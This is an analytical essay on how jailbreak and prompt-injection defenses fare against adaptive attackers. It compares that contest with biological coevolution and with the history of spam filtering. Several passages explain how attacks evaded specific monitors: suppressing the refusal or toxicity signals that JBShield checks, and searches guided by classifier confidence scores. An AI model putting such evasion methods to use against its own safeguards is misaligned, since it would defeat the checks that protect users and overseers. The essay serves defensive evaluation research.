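On the newest models, the gap can be proportionally large even when it is only a few percentage points. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* found a confirmed attack success rate of at most 0.2% in campaigns of 50,000 attempts with disguised requests. An adaptive tree search, in which a model keeps rewriting the most promising prompts, succeeded 5.02% of the time against Fable 5 and 8.75% against Fable 5.1. Part of the difference between the two models arose because Fable 5 more often declined to engage at all. Among the prompts each model answered, the rates were 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1.

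### When the defense's own developers test it adaptively

A developer can run an adaptive test and still get a misleading result, as happened with JBShield, which monitors a model's internal activity. It scores how "toxic" a request appears and how much the request resembles a jailbreak, and flags it only if both scores exceed their thresholds. Its developers reported an attack success rate of 0% on Llama 3 8B, even against a version of GCG modified to target the defense.

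Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, could not reproduce that adaptive attack because the original paper did not describe the attack's objective in detail and the code was not public. They built their own in stages. An attack that only suppressed the model's tendency to refuse got past the monitor and produced a harmful answer in at most 6.1% of cases. An attack that focused on the toxicity score reached 50%, although many of the prompts that evaded detection produced nothing harmful. Combining the two aims raised the best result to 53.4%.

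That percentage counts only the 88 of 100 prompts for which the search produced a candidate suffix, so the attack succeeded on about 47 of the original 100. The weakness came from requiring both scores to be high, which let an attacker escape by lowering either one. Recalibrating JBShield with different amounts of data did not help much, and the ASR stayed between 43.6% and 64.1%.

Derya and Sunar also proposed a replacement that compares a request's internal traces at three layers of the model with those of ordinary harmless and harmful requests. It caught all 164 prompts from their first attack. They then attacked it with full knowledge of its design and succeeded only 7% of the time, using 13 times as many search steps.

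But the replacement caught only 58% of prompts from PAIR, an older method in which a language model rewrites requests in natural prose, while JBShield had caught 77%. An attacker facing the new monitor could use PAIR, and the 42% of prompts that got through may well include more successful jailbreaks than the 7% from the tailored attack. The developers of the new defense had carefully adapted one kind of attack, but not necessarily the best one.

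### Weaknesses in the evidence

None of these studies chose defenses at random. Nasr et al. aimed to cover a range of well-known techniques, but left out systems that plan all of an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted material, because injections could not succeed against them in most of the chosen scenarios. He et al. also excluded these systems. The results therefore apply to defenses that rely on a model or classifier to recognise attacks, and can't show that every kind of defense fails.

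The comparisons also give the adaptive attacker advantages other than adaptation. In the table of search results, the static attack is one template, while the adaptive attacker could send 800 queries. Sending 800 varied but untailored injections would also have produced some of the increase. The tests by Zhan and colleagues and by Jain and colleagues are smaller but provide better evidence that adaptation matters, because each changed the attacker's information while keeping the method or the number of attempts similar.

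The search against filters was guided by confidence scores that a company would not normally reveal. The scores probably made the search more efficient, but Nasr and colleagues did not report the same search without them. The contest partly fills that gap, because its participants did not know which defense they faced, or whether there was one, and still produced 123 successful injections against the filters under the strictest conditions.

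Automated judges may also inflate results, because an attacker that optimizes for a score may raise it without causing any harm. Nasr and colleagues saw this with StruQ, where the attacking model learned that repeating a phrase many times made the target more likely to echo it. They checked all their successful attacks by hand for this reason. The agent benchmarks are less exposed because they check results with ordinary code, though the contest organizers still had to overrule some automatic verdicts.

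Adaptive tests can also make a defense look stronger than it is. *AutoDojo* recorded some adaptive ASRs below the static ones, especially for weak defenses, because its rules required every new injection to differ from the stored ones. The attackers in *Adaptive Adversaries* were commercial models that sometimes refused to write attacks. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a defense for agents, describes an adaptive attack that never got a useful signal from the target and so had nothing to improve on. The researchers did not count this as a success for their defense because they did not consider a failed search evidence of robustness.

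### Is the attacker realistic?

One objection is that few real attackers have unlimited computing power and a full description of the defense. *RAISED* makes a moderate version of this objection. It claims robustness only against injections written without reference to the particular model, and it treats adaptive attack as a separate question because an adaptive attacker can also query the target repeatedly. The non-adaptive case describes some real attackers well. Someone who plants an injection on a public web page may not know which agents will read it, and may never learn whether it worked.

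Nasr and colleagues reply that security researchers have long assumed a knowledgeable attacker with ample computing power, so that a test measures the defense rather than the limits of a particular attacker. They were asking whether the defenses work, not how hard each one is to break. They accept that a defense can rely on computational difficulty, as good encryption does, which would take more computation to break than current technology can supply. But they do not consider a defense secure if a rented cluster of graphics processors could break it within a day, as it could with many of these defenses.

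The reply is convincing when a developer publishes a defense and calls it robust. It is less helpful to a company deciding whether a defense is worth deploying, because making attacks take more effort has some value, particularly if the company can ban accounts or patch weaknesses in the meantime. A test with an unlimited budget doesn't measure how much time the defense gives the company to do this.

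However, most of the measured breaks did not need an extraordinary attacker. The search beat MELON 76% of the time without any information about the defense. Its successful attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro took a median of 13 to 46 queries, depending on the defense. The attackers in *Adaptive Adversaries* had 15 attempts and saw only the response and a verdict for each. The objection applies more strongly to the studies by Zhan and colleagues and by Derya and Sunar, whose attacks required white-box access.

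### Defenses that held up better

The clearest success is a check that uses no language model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations meant to stop a model from leaking secrets, using an automated attacker that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held was ordinary application code that inspected each response before the user saw it, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. This works because the developer knows exactly which secrets to look for, whereas no comparable list exists of every dangerous answer a jailbreak might produce.

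Systems that plan before reading untrusted material have a similar structural advantage, since an injection that arrives after the plan is final cannot add an action to it. But they suit a limited range of tasks, because an agent that has to read an email to find out what to do next, for example, can't finish its plan first.

Results are mixed among defenses that do rely on a model. PIGuard kept the search's success rate below 72% on every model that Nasr and colleagues tried, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%. The choice of underlying model mattered at least as much as most of the added defenses. The search succeeded 75% of the time against GPT-5 Mini with no defense, a lower rate than against Gemini with any defense except PIGuard. Adding Spotlighting to GPT-5 Mini reduced the rate to 47%, an exception to the researchers' general conclusion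 that defensive prompts add nothing, although each figure rests on a single search run per case.

A defensive prompt also helped in one experiment by Jain and colleagues, who added a paragraph telling the model to trust the original task over later additions that contradicted it. Across six scenarios, the adaptive attack success rate fell from 40.7% to 25.9%. Most of the benefit came in scenarios where the attacker faked authority. In the one with forged reviewer scores, successful attacks fell from 13 in 45 contests to none. In the password scenario, the attacker succeeded in 18 of 45 contests both with and without the paragraph.

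A model trained by He and colleagues checks whether each action follows from the user's task, instead of looking for text that resembles an injection. None of their six adaptive attacks succeeded more than 7.5% of the time, and the model completed nearly as many ordinary tasks as before. This is the best adaptive result for a trained defense in these studies. But the researchers tested their own defense with existing attack methods, which searched against the defended model but were not redesigned to exploit its reasoning, and JBShield looked just as strong at the same stage of testing.

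Google DeepMind has deployed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report that these probes match the accuracy of language-model classifiers that need much more compute, and that they handle long inputs better than earlier designs. The researchers also state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks.

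## What coevolution theory predicts about attackers and defenders

Nearly all the tests so far used a frozen defense, one that stays the same while attacks change. In practice, developers patch the weaknesses attackers find, attackers look for new ones, and the cycle continues. Biologists call this mutual adaptation coevolution, and they have studied it for decades in predators and prey and in parasites and hosts. They have theories about where such contests lead and an experimental method for telling whether one side is improving or merely keeping up.

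### The Red Queen hypothesis

In 1973 the evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen published a paper about extinction in a journal he had started himself. According to *Reconciling taxon senescence with the Red Queen’s Hypothesis* (2017), he had wanted to show that groups of organisms become more likely to die out as they age, but found that they do not. For each large group, such as the ammonites, he plotted how many of its members had survived to each age. On a logarithmic scale the points fell close to a straight line, which is the pattern that a constant risk of extinction produces:

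N(t) = N₀ e^(−δt)

Here N₀ is the number of species at the start, N(t) is the number left after time t, and δ is the extinction rate. If half the species disappear within five million years, half of the remainder disappear in the next five million. A species that has lasted a long time is no safer than a new one. The rate differed between groups; early trilobites, for example, died out about twice as fast as late ones.

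This was odd, because natural selection should make species better at surviving. Van Valen proposed that a species' surroundings consist largely of other species, which are evolving too. When one species does better, others in the same ecological niche do worse, and in the long run the gains and losses roughly cancel. He named the idea after the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who must run as fast as she can to stay in place.

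In his 1973 paper, Van Valen thought of fitness in terms of extinction, and he wrote about whole communities of species, not just pairs of enemies. He argued that living things could keep each other evolving without any change in the climate or landscape, but he didn't rule out physical causes or deny that species improve over time. *The Original Red Queen's Hypothesis* (2010), an Occam's Typewriter blog post that works through the paper, calls the now-common summary, that fitness stays constant because the environment keeps changing, a subtle misrepresentation. Evolutionary geneticists later used the hypothesis to explain why sex evolved.

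Biologists still dispute the extinction law. In *Taxonomic Survivorship Curves* (1979), Van Valen maintained that it held, within observed error, for all or almost all ecologically uniform groups with available data. But Nautilus reported that researchers at the University of Zurich rejected it for sharks and rays after modeling 20,000 fossils from the past 145 million years. The broader idea that enemies keep each other evolving can be true even if the extinction law is false. In *Running with the Red Queen* (2014), Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues call the law controversial but review evidence for continual coevolution in many pairs of species.

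The Red Queen hypothesis matters for jailbreaks because it distinguishes absolute from relative improvement. If attackers succeed against a company's newest model 5% of the time, year after year, that could mean that neither side has improved or that both have improved a great deal.

### Arms races and unequal stakes

An adaptation in one species can change the selection pressures on another, which then evolves a counter-adaptation. *Arms races between and within species* (Dawkins and Krebs, 1979) describes how this may become a runaway escalation, or "arms race", if it keeps happening in both directions. The paper's best-known suggestion about what might put one side ahead is the life-dinner principle, which says that the rabbit runs faster than the fox because the rabbit is running for its life and the fox only for its dinner. Losing is worse for the rabbit, so natural selection should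 act more strongly on rabbits.

Applied directly to jailbreaks, this argument would favor the defender, because a failed attempt usually uses up one of the attacker's queries, while a successful one could do serious harm. But the biological argument has a gap, which *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey* (McLean, Herberstein and Kokko, 2024) examines with a mathematical model. Losing a single encounter is worse for the prey, but the strength of selection also depends on how often each animal has them. Prey usually outnumber predators, so an individual rabbit may seldom meet a fox, while the fox depends on rabbits all the time. Biologists call this the rare-enemy principle.

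In the model, selection is stronger on the prey only if

b < (ap)² × (N_pred / N_prey) × (μ_pred / μ_prey)

where b is how sensitive predators are to starvation, a is the number of attacks each predator makes per unit of time, and p is the share that succeed. N is the size of each population and μ is its death rate from all other causes. Suppose each predator makes one attack per unit of time, half of the attacks succeed, and the two species die of other causes at the same rate. With equal numbers of predators and prey, selection is stronger on the prey whenever b is below 0.25. With a hundred prey for every predator, the threshold drops to 0.0025, and selection is stronger on the predators for any b above that. If nothing else kills either species, selection is equally strong on both, however sensitive the predators are to hunger. McLean and colleagues conclude that the life-dinner principle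 holds only when all else is equal, and that other factors override it surprisingly easily.

Attackers and developers differ in a similar way. An attacker's only task is to get past the defense, but a developer also has to make the model fast, cheap and useful to people who will never attempt a jailbreak, so high stakes alone are a poor reason to expect defenders to stay ahead. Developers also have little to respond to if they see few attacks or don't notice them.

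### Escalation and fluctuating selection

The course of coevolution depends on what decides each encounter. In some pairs of species, the side with the larger trait wins. The camellia protects its seeds with a thick fruit wall, and the camellia weevil bores through the wall with a long snout. Thicker walls favor longer snouts, which in turn favor thicker walls. This escalation expands the range of opponents each side can beat, so a wall that stops today's weevils would also have stopped their ancestors.

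In other host-parasite pairs, a parasite can infect only hosts whose genetic type it matches. Parasites that match the most common host type spread, which makes that type rarer, while hosts of rare types escape infection and multiply. The parasites then adapt to the new common type and become worse at infecting the old one, which can return. Biologists call this fluctuating selection. The mix of types keeps changing, but neither side becomes better overall.

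Brockhurst and colleagues also describe a "chase", in which the victim keeps evolving away from what its enemy can exploit, and the enemy evolves to follow. This requires traits that can vary in many directions. In their example, the crossbill's bill tracks the shape of the lodgepole pine's cones.

Jailbreaks look most like a chase, because an attacker can change a request's wording, encoding, framing or supposed speaker. A parasite chases its host because it has to match it, but here the defender chases the attacker, because a filter trained on known attacks has to match the attack. Antibodies also have to match the pathogen they target. *Host–parasite coevolution and patterns of adaptation across time and space* (Gandon, Buckling and colleagues, 2008) describes a patient with chronic hepatitis C whose blood researchers sampled over many years. Plasma from 1990 could not neutralize the virus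 from either 1977 or 1990. Plasma taken a year later neutralized the 1990 virus, but still not the 1977 one.

Something similar could happen to a model whose developers retrain it only on the latest jailbreaks, depending on how well it retains its resistance to older ones. Gandon and colleagues make the same point about influenza, where the advantage of a changed virus depends on how long recovered people stay immune to earlier strains. Unlike an immune system, a developer can store every known attack and train on all of them, but storing attacks is much easier than making a model resist them.

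### The cost of resistance

A defense usually has drawbacks even when nobody is attacking. In bacteria, these drawbacks can determine which kind of coevolution takes place. Many laboratory experiments have studied the soil bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and a virus that infects it, phage phi-2. At first the two are in an arms race, in which the bacteria become resistant to more and more phages and the phages become able to infect more and more bacteria. Over about sixty rounds of growth, the drawbacks of resistance accumulate and the arms race gives way to fluctuating selection, according to *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics* (2025). Brockhurst and colleagues explain that the accumulated drawbacks leave the bacteria less able to keep adding resistance. New types still replace old ones, but the range of opponents each side can beat stops growing.

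The same two species escalate in a nutrient-rich liquid but fluctuate from the beginning in soil, where nutrients are scarce and resistance reduces fitness more.

The nearest counterpart in AI models is over-refusal, the blocking of harmless requests, along with slower responses and higher computing bills. One defense, PIGuard, nearly halved the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed. A developer who keeps adding defenses like it will eventually have to loosen some of them or lose users, and attacks that had been blocked may then work again. Fable 5.1 was easier to break than Fable 5, partly because it declined fewer prompts. That is consistent with this trade-off, but two releases are too few to establish a pattern.

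Developers can also deliberately reduce the compute that defenses need, as with the staged checks in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. If such reductions keep pace with new attacks, defenses could keep accumulating for much longer than they do in bacteria.

Attackers and defenders do not always keep adapting to each other, but the exceptions seem to involve removing something the attacker cannot do without. In early experiments with *E. coli*, coevolution stopped after 0.5 to 1.5 cycles, where a full cycle is one new defense followed by one new way around it. *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes* explains that the bacteria usually changed the surface molecule the phage attached to, and the phage could not evolve a way around the change. The application code that kept a model from leaking secrets is comparable because it blocks the route the attack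 needs instead of trying to recognize the attack.

### Time-shift experiments

Testing hosts against parasites from the same date is a poor way to detect coevolution. If both improve equally, the infection rate stays flat, as it would if neither had changed. A time-shift experiment avoids this problem by testing each side against opponents from other dates.

Researchers let hosts and parasites evolve together and store samples from several dates, usually by freezing them. They later revive the samples and test hosts from one date against parasites from several. For instance, they might expose hosts from week 10 to parasites from weeks 8, 10 and 12 under the same conditions and record what share of the hosts each batch infects. The hosts are the same in all three pairings, so a consistent difference must come from the parasites. Repeating the test with hosts from other weeks guards against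 one unusual date skewing the result. The researchers can then hold the parasites fixed and vary the hosts to see whether the hosts have adapted too. *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* explains that if each side does best against opponents from the past and worst against those from the future, the two are escalating.

Angus Buckling and Paul Rainey found this pattern in 2002. They grew several populations of *P. fluorescens* with phage phi-2, repeatedly transferring samples of each to fresh medium. They then tested bacteria against phages from the same transfer and from two transfers (about 14 bacterial generations) earlier and later. The earlier phages infected fewer of the bacteria than contemporary phages did, and the later ones infected more. Buckling and Rainey also compared samples separated by tens of transfers, and Gandon and colleagues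 judge the results consistent with an arms race over that longer period too.

A study of a pond in Belgium found a different pattern. The water flea *Daphnia magna* and its bacterial parasite *Pasteuria ramosa* both leave dormant stages that stay viable in the mud for decades. In *Host–parasite 'Red Queen' dynamics archived in pond sediment* (2007), Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues took two cores of this mud and cut them into two-centimeter layers, each covering about two to four years. They hatched water fleas from each layer and exposed them to parasites from the layer below (the past), the same layer, and the layer above (the future).

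Contemporary parasites infected 65% of the water fleas on average, compared with 55% for past parasites and 57% for future ones. They infected more than past parasites did at 10 of the 13 depths compared, and more than future parasites did at 11. But the overall effect of the time shift was only at the usual threshold of statistical significance (P = 0.05). It was clearer in the first core, where Decaestecker and colleagues had three parasite samples per layer, and not significant in the second, where they had only one. An earlier study of a similar system at another site, with a different design and a shift of one year, found no evidence of coevolution.

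The future parasites' poor performance suggests that they had adapted to later hosts and lost some of their ability to infect earlier ones. In a simple arms race, they should have done best. The parasites' ability to infect hosts from their own time showed no net change over the whole period, but they produced more and more spores and did increasing damage to the water fleas' fertility. Successful jailbreaks could likewise become more harmful without any change in the attack success rate.

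### Why the length of the shift matters

The two experiments cannot be compared without knowing how long each shift was relative to the pace of evolution. Gandon and colleagues show this with a simple model of fluctuating selection, in which the hosts and the parasites each have two types and the frequencies rise and fall in regular waves. The parasites' average success against hosts sampled at a distance D in time is

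W(D) = ½ + A A′ cos(C − 2πD/T)

A and A′ are the sizes of the two waves, T is the length of a full cycle, and C is how far the parasites lag behind the hosts, expressed as an angle. D is positive for parasites from the future and negative for parasites from the past. With both waves at 0.3 and parasites that lag by an eighth of a cycle, the formula gives these results for a single pair of populations:

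| Length of the time shift | Past parasites | Contemporary parasites | Future parasites |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of a cycle | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Half a cycle | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| A full cycle | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The shortest time shift shows a steady rise that looks like an arms race. A shift of half a cycle shows a peak in the present, like the one in the pond, and a shift of a full cycle makes it look as though nothing is evolving. Escalation would produce a continuing rise whatever the length of the shift. So a short shift can show that the parasites are adapting, but longer ones are needed to tell which kind of coevolution is under way.

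Pooling samples over time blurs the pattern further. In this model, pooling half a cycle shrinks the differences to about 41% of their full size, and pooling a full cycle erases them. Each layer of pond mud held about 10 to 20 generations of water fleas. In simulations by Decaestecker and colleagues, parasites from the near future did best in single generations, but contemporary parasites did best when results were averaged over several generations. They attributed this change to the averaging. Gandon and colleagues suspect the longer time shift caused it, because the simulations had increased both together.

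The result of a time-shift experiment depends on the sampling as well as on the organisms. For this sort of reason, Sabrina Gaba and Dieter Ebert, who reviewed the method in 2009, recommend combining it with models. A model can help researchers choose time shifts that would distinguish between the explanations they are considering.

### Where attackers and developers differ from parasites and hosts

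Phages adapt through random mutation and natural selection, but a human attacker can read about a defense and aim at its weak point, as Nasr and colleagues did with MELON. Attackers can also share a working jailbreak with thousands of strangers the day they find it, while a phage passes on a useful mutation mainly to its descendants. The attackers' lag may therefore be very short, and it need not stay constant as it does in the model.

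Old attacks can also return more abruptly than rare parasite types, which need many generations to become common again. An attacker who saved an old prompt can reuse it within minutes of a developer loosening the filter that had blocked it.

Defenders differ from hosts at least as much. Fluctuating selection depends on variety, because a parasite that specializes in the common hosts leaves the rare ones alone. A company that runs one model for all its users has no such variety, so an attack may work on every copy until the company patches the model, and then on none. Without variety, the mechanism that drives the cycles in the pond is missing, at least within a single service. Models vary more across companies. The successful inputs that Jain and colleagues replayed seldom worked against other models, so attackers who concentrate on the most popular model might leave users of other models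 safer. Downloaded models are another exception, because the developer can't update them.

Unlike water fleas, which can't encounter next year's parasites in advance, developers can also hire people to attack a model before its release and so prepare for attacks that no outsider has tried yet.

The greatest difficulty for the analogy may be inheritance. Young water fleas inherit resistance from their parents, but a new AI model may have a different design and training data from the model it replaces, so its weaknesses may have little to do with the old model's. If an old jailbreak fails on the new model, the developers may have learned to stop it, or the model may just differ in some way that blocks it. A patched version of the same model is much closer to a descendant, as is a filter that a developer carries over from one model to the next. A time-shift grid for jailbreaks would have to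 record whether the model was replaced or patched and whether the filter changed.

A completely new model may be more like a host species that a parasite has only just reached. Brockhurst and colleagues expect such encounters to begin with rapid adaptation in one direction, because neither side has yet adjusted to the other. Attackers and developers might likewise make their fastest gains soon after a release.

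### Which predictions survive

Regular cycles do not carry over to jailbreaks, because they depend on diverse hosts, inherited traits and a fairly steady lag. There is also no good reason to assume that a defense's chance of failing is constant over time, as Van Valen thought the risk of extinction was. He was describing whole groups of species over millions of years, whereas a single defense might attract many attacks in its first week and few after that. The life-dinner principle is unreliable even for animals, so it is a weak basis for predictions about jailbreaks.

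The safest prediction is that attacks developed before a defense's release will tend to do worse against it than attacks developed shortly afterwards. Escalation and fluctuating selection both produce this pattern over short periods, so the prediction does not depend on which one describes jailbreaks better. It requires only that developers respond to the attacks they have seen and that attackers respond to the new defense. Planning and copying should strengthen the effect. This is a general reason to expect a static-adaptive gap, but the 10-point difference between past and contemporary parasites in the pond does not indicate how large that gap should be.

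Newer attacks are not always stronger. Parasites from later in the pond's history were worse at infecting the older water fleas than parasites from the fleas' own time, and attacks tuned to this year's models may likewise fail on a model from three years ago. A developer who still runs an old model would need to test it against attacks from the model's own time as well as the latest ones.

The Red Queen's point about relative improvement also still holds, because it depends on both sides changing, not on how they change. A company that tests each new model only against that year's attacks cannot tell from a steady success rate whether its defenses have improved. It would need to keep its old models and attacks, then test the old models against new attacks and the new models against old attacks.

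Coevolution theory predicts more tentatively that old attacks will return. Developers can retain what they have learned better than a population of bacteria can, and nothing forces them to drop a defense that has few drawbacks. Old attacks should come back mainly where resisting them has serious drawbacks, for example after a developer relaxes a filter that had been blocking too many harmless requests, or replaces a model without carrying over the training that protected it. Replaying dated attacks against successive versions, and measuring over-refusal in each, would show whether resistance to old attacks rises and falls with over-refusal.

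## What happened to spam filters when spammers adapted

Email spam is one of the longest-running contests between classifiers and people trying to get past them. Researchers have archived spam since the late 1990s and can still run old versions of open-source filters, so they can test old filters on new spam and new filters on old spam. They have also studied filters that kept learning.

### How a word filter scores a message

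In the early 2000s the most popular design was the naive Bayes filter, which counts how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. It treats every word as a separate piece of evidence and adds up the results on a logarithmic scale:

log odds of spam = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(wordᵢ | spam) / P(wordᵢ | legitimate)]

The filter blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose half of all mail is spam, so the first term is zero, and the filter blocks anything with odds above 10 to 1, which is 2.3 on the natural log scale. These invented figures show what happens when a spammer adds three innocent words to an advertisement:

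| Word | Where it is more common | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| refinance | 20 times as common in spam | +3.0 |
| click | 5 times as common in spam | +1.6 |
| free | 4 times as common in spam | +1.4 |
| **Original message** | odds of 400 to 1: blocked | **6.0** |
| meeting | 5 times as common in legitimate mail | −1.6 |
| Tuesday | 4 times as common in legitimate mail | −1.4 |
| attached | 3 times as common in legitimate mail | −1.1 |
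| **Padded message** | odds of about 7 to 1: delivered | **1.9** |

The advertisement hasn't changed. Spammers also disguised the words that counted against a message, breaking them up with punctuation or invisible formatting code so that the filter no longer matched them.

### Attacks with innocent words

Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), measured how many added words it took to get half of all blocked spam through. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labeled. Both add up word weights, but the maximum entropy filter chooses its weights to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible.

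Adding random dictionary words to a message made it look more like spam, probably because so many spammers had already tried them. Adding words common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked much better, and a spammer who could send test messages to the filter did better still.

| How the spammer chose the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Best public word list, no test messages | 112 words | 149 words |
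| First good words found by testing | 59 words (3,083 tests) | 20 words (4,262 tests) |
| Best words found by testing | 29 words (61,982 tests) | 9 words (68,987 tests) |

A developer who compared the two filters on unmodified mail would have picked the maximum entropy filter, which missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes. But a spammer who could test messages needed far fewer words to beat the maximum entropy filter than to beat naive Bayes, because it gave some words very large weights.

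With the word lists found by testing, the filters blocked between 63% and more than 99% less spam, depending on the filter and the list. After Lowd and Meek retrained each filter on padded spam, it blocked about as much as it had before the attack. But they retrained and retested the filters with the same word lists, so this was a static test of the repaired filters. They called the experiment preliminary and noted that retraining works only if it is faster than the spammers' search for new words.

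Retraining can also make a filter block legitimate mail, since a filter that sees ordinary words in spam may start to treat them as suspicious. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes two tests in which adding common words to spam had this effect. The share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in the other.

### Filtering as a game

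Designers can try to build filters that account for a spammer's next trick before it appears. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modeled filtering as a game in which each side has its own gains and losses. In their simplest version, the spammer gains 20 points for each spam delivered and loses one point for each word added. The spammer finds the fewest added words that will get a message through and adds them if there are fewer than 20.

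The filter then works backwards. If A(x) is what the spammer sends in place of an original message x, the probability of seeing a particular message x′ as spam is

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every x for which A(x) = x′

An innocent-looking message therefore becomes suspicious if it is the cheapest disguise for many likely spams.

Dalvi and colleagues compared an ordinary naive Bayes filter with one that anticipated the spammer's changes, using 481 spams and 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the unaltered spams. Once the spammer could add words, it missed all 481, while the filter that anticipated the additions missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the anticipating filter missed 164 spams and the ordinary filter missed 408.

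These results assume that the filter is built with knowledge of the spammer's costs and method, and that the spammer doesn't know the filter has changed. Lowd and Meek considered this unrealistic. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. The spammer used the words the filter rated most innocent until the filter counted them as signs of spam, then dropped them. Once the words were gone from spam, the next filter rated them as innocent again, and the spammer went back to using them.

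This resembles the fluctuating selection seen in some parasites and hosts, but it doesn't need a varied population of defenders, only a filter that loses what it learned from earlier mail. The simulation trained each new word model on just the latest round of mail. A model trained on earlier rounds as well might have kept treating the old words as signs of spam.

### Old filters against new spam

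Real spam shows a similar turnover of techniques. In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (2010), Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues ran something close to a time-shift experiment. They tested each of six releases of the open-source filter SpamAssassin, dated from 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million spams collected between 1998 and 2010. SpamAssassin applies hundreds of rules, each looking for one feature of spam, such as a misspelling of "Viagra", and adds up the points for the rules that match.

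The new rules in each release matched spam from around the release date best and later spam less well. The exception was the 2009 release, which spammers had had little time to react to. For over 65% of the spam from 2006, more rules matched from the January 2007 release than from any other, but this was true of less than 30% of the spam from 2007. This fits the prediction that attacks predating a defense do worse against it than later attacks. Some of the decline would probably have happened even if spammers hadn't adapted, because spam also changes as products and scams come and go.

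Calais Guerra and colleagues then compared how common each technique was before and after SpamAssassin began to detect it:

| Feature of the spam | Share of spam before | Share of spam after |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid Outlook message ID | 23% | 1% |
| Invalid date | 23% | 4% |
| Subject line in capitals | 13% | 1% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 1% | 5% |
| Sending computer named after a temporary internet address | 1% | 7% |
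| Drug name in the sender's name | 1% | 8% |

Most of the features that died out were easy to change. A spammer could correct a badly forged date or message ID by updating the mailing software, but a sending computer's name may be harder to change for a spammer who relies on hijacked machines. Calais Guerra and colleagues also point out that spam comes from many senders, some of whom use old software or still expect old tricks to work. In 2010 the newest release was the best match for only 60% of spam.

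A 2006 study by Calton Pu and Steve Webb sorted spamming techniques into those that died out, those that coexisted with filters and those with a more complex history. They thought spammers had abandoned one technique, hiding words with HTML formatting code, because filters had learned to detect it. SpamAssassin's rules against it came out in June 2004, but its use had begun to decline in late 2003. If filters caused the decline, other filters must have started it.

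In *Spam Construction Trends* (2008), Irwin and Friedman repeated the study on 169,274 messages from 2003 to 2007. They classed 51% of the techniques as extinct, close to Pu and Webb's 48%, but 31% as coexisting, compared with Pu and Webb's 13%. Pu and Webb had not published their exact method, so Irwin and Friedman had to devise their own definitions, which counted a technique as extinct even if it had hardly ever appeared. Neither study therefore shows that filters drove half of all techniques out of use.

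Some old techniques also appear to have returned. The kind of spam that the 2007 release matched best became rarer after that release but was increasing again by 2010. Calais Guerra and colleagues suggest that spammers may have noticed that the 2009 release, which dropped 253 rules, was worse at catching it. They recommend combining old and new filters. An undergraduate project at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, *The evolution of spam and SpamAssassin*, followed both sides for two years and found little change in the filter's effectiveness, as one would expect under the Red Queen hypothesis when both sides improve.

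Around 2006, many spammers moved the advertisement into a picture, often adding harmless text for the filter to read. Developers responded with software that read the words in pictures or recognized copies of known spam pictures. Spammers then tilted the letters, added specks and made each copy slightly different. A collection of text-only spam would not have shown that these changes were coming.

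### What the TREC Spam Track tested

Fawcett (2003), in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, complained that researchers usually treated filtering as a static text classification problem. The share of spam in their datasets ranged from 17% to 88%, and in one person's mail it varied from 32% to 90% within a month. Blocking a legitimate message is usually much worse than delivering spam, so which of two filters is better can depend on how much spam arrives that day. The vocabulary of spam changes over time, as in 2002, when words such as "Nigeria" and "assistance" surged together during a wave of bank-transfer scams. Spammers also change their messages in response to filters, which a static dataset cannot reproduce.

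The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), organized by NIST, ran a Spam Track from 2005 to 2007 that addressed some of these problems. Each filter received messages one at a time in chronological order. It labeled each message as spam or legitimate and gave it a spam score, then received the correct label and could learn from it before the next message arrived. The main measure was the chance that a randomly chosen spam message would get a lower spam score than a randomly chosen legitimate one.

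This procedure simulated what *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview* (Cormack, 2006) calls an ideal user, who gives the correct label immediately. Real people read their mail in batches, so in 2006 the organizers added a test in which labels arrived an average of 500 to 1,000 messages late. With a few exceptions, the filters did worse. The next year's public collection had 75,419 messages, and *TREC 2007 Public Corpus* (Cormack and Lynam, 2007) describes a version with labels for only the first 10,000.

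Real users also leave many messages unlabeled and mislabel some. In 2006, Cormack considered withholding some labels but argued that this would only be equivalent to using a smaller training set. That would be true if the missing labels were random, but people probably label fewer of the messages that a filter has hidden in a spam folder, including legitimate ones blocked by mistake.

The Spam Track also left out the spammer's response, because it used previously collected messages that could not change to suit the filter being tested. Spammers had written them to get past the filters in use at the time. In the public English collection for 2006, nearly all the spam came from a single month, and the organizers altered the dates to match the legitimate mail. The track therefore used fixed attacks to test defenses that learn. Most adaptive jailbreak tests do the reverse, with attacks that adapt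 and a defense that stays fixed.

### Why email stayed usable

Frozen filters could work well for months when nobody targeted them. In *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters*, Martins da Cruz and Cormack (2009) trained filters on messages of different ages and tested them on one month of mail from each of two people. They used the same kind of error measure as TREC. For the first person, the error was 0.02% with training messages from the previous month and 0.1–0.2% with messages six or seven months old. For the second, it rose from about 0.015% to 0.025% over ten months, a change within the margin of error.

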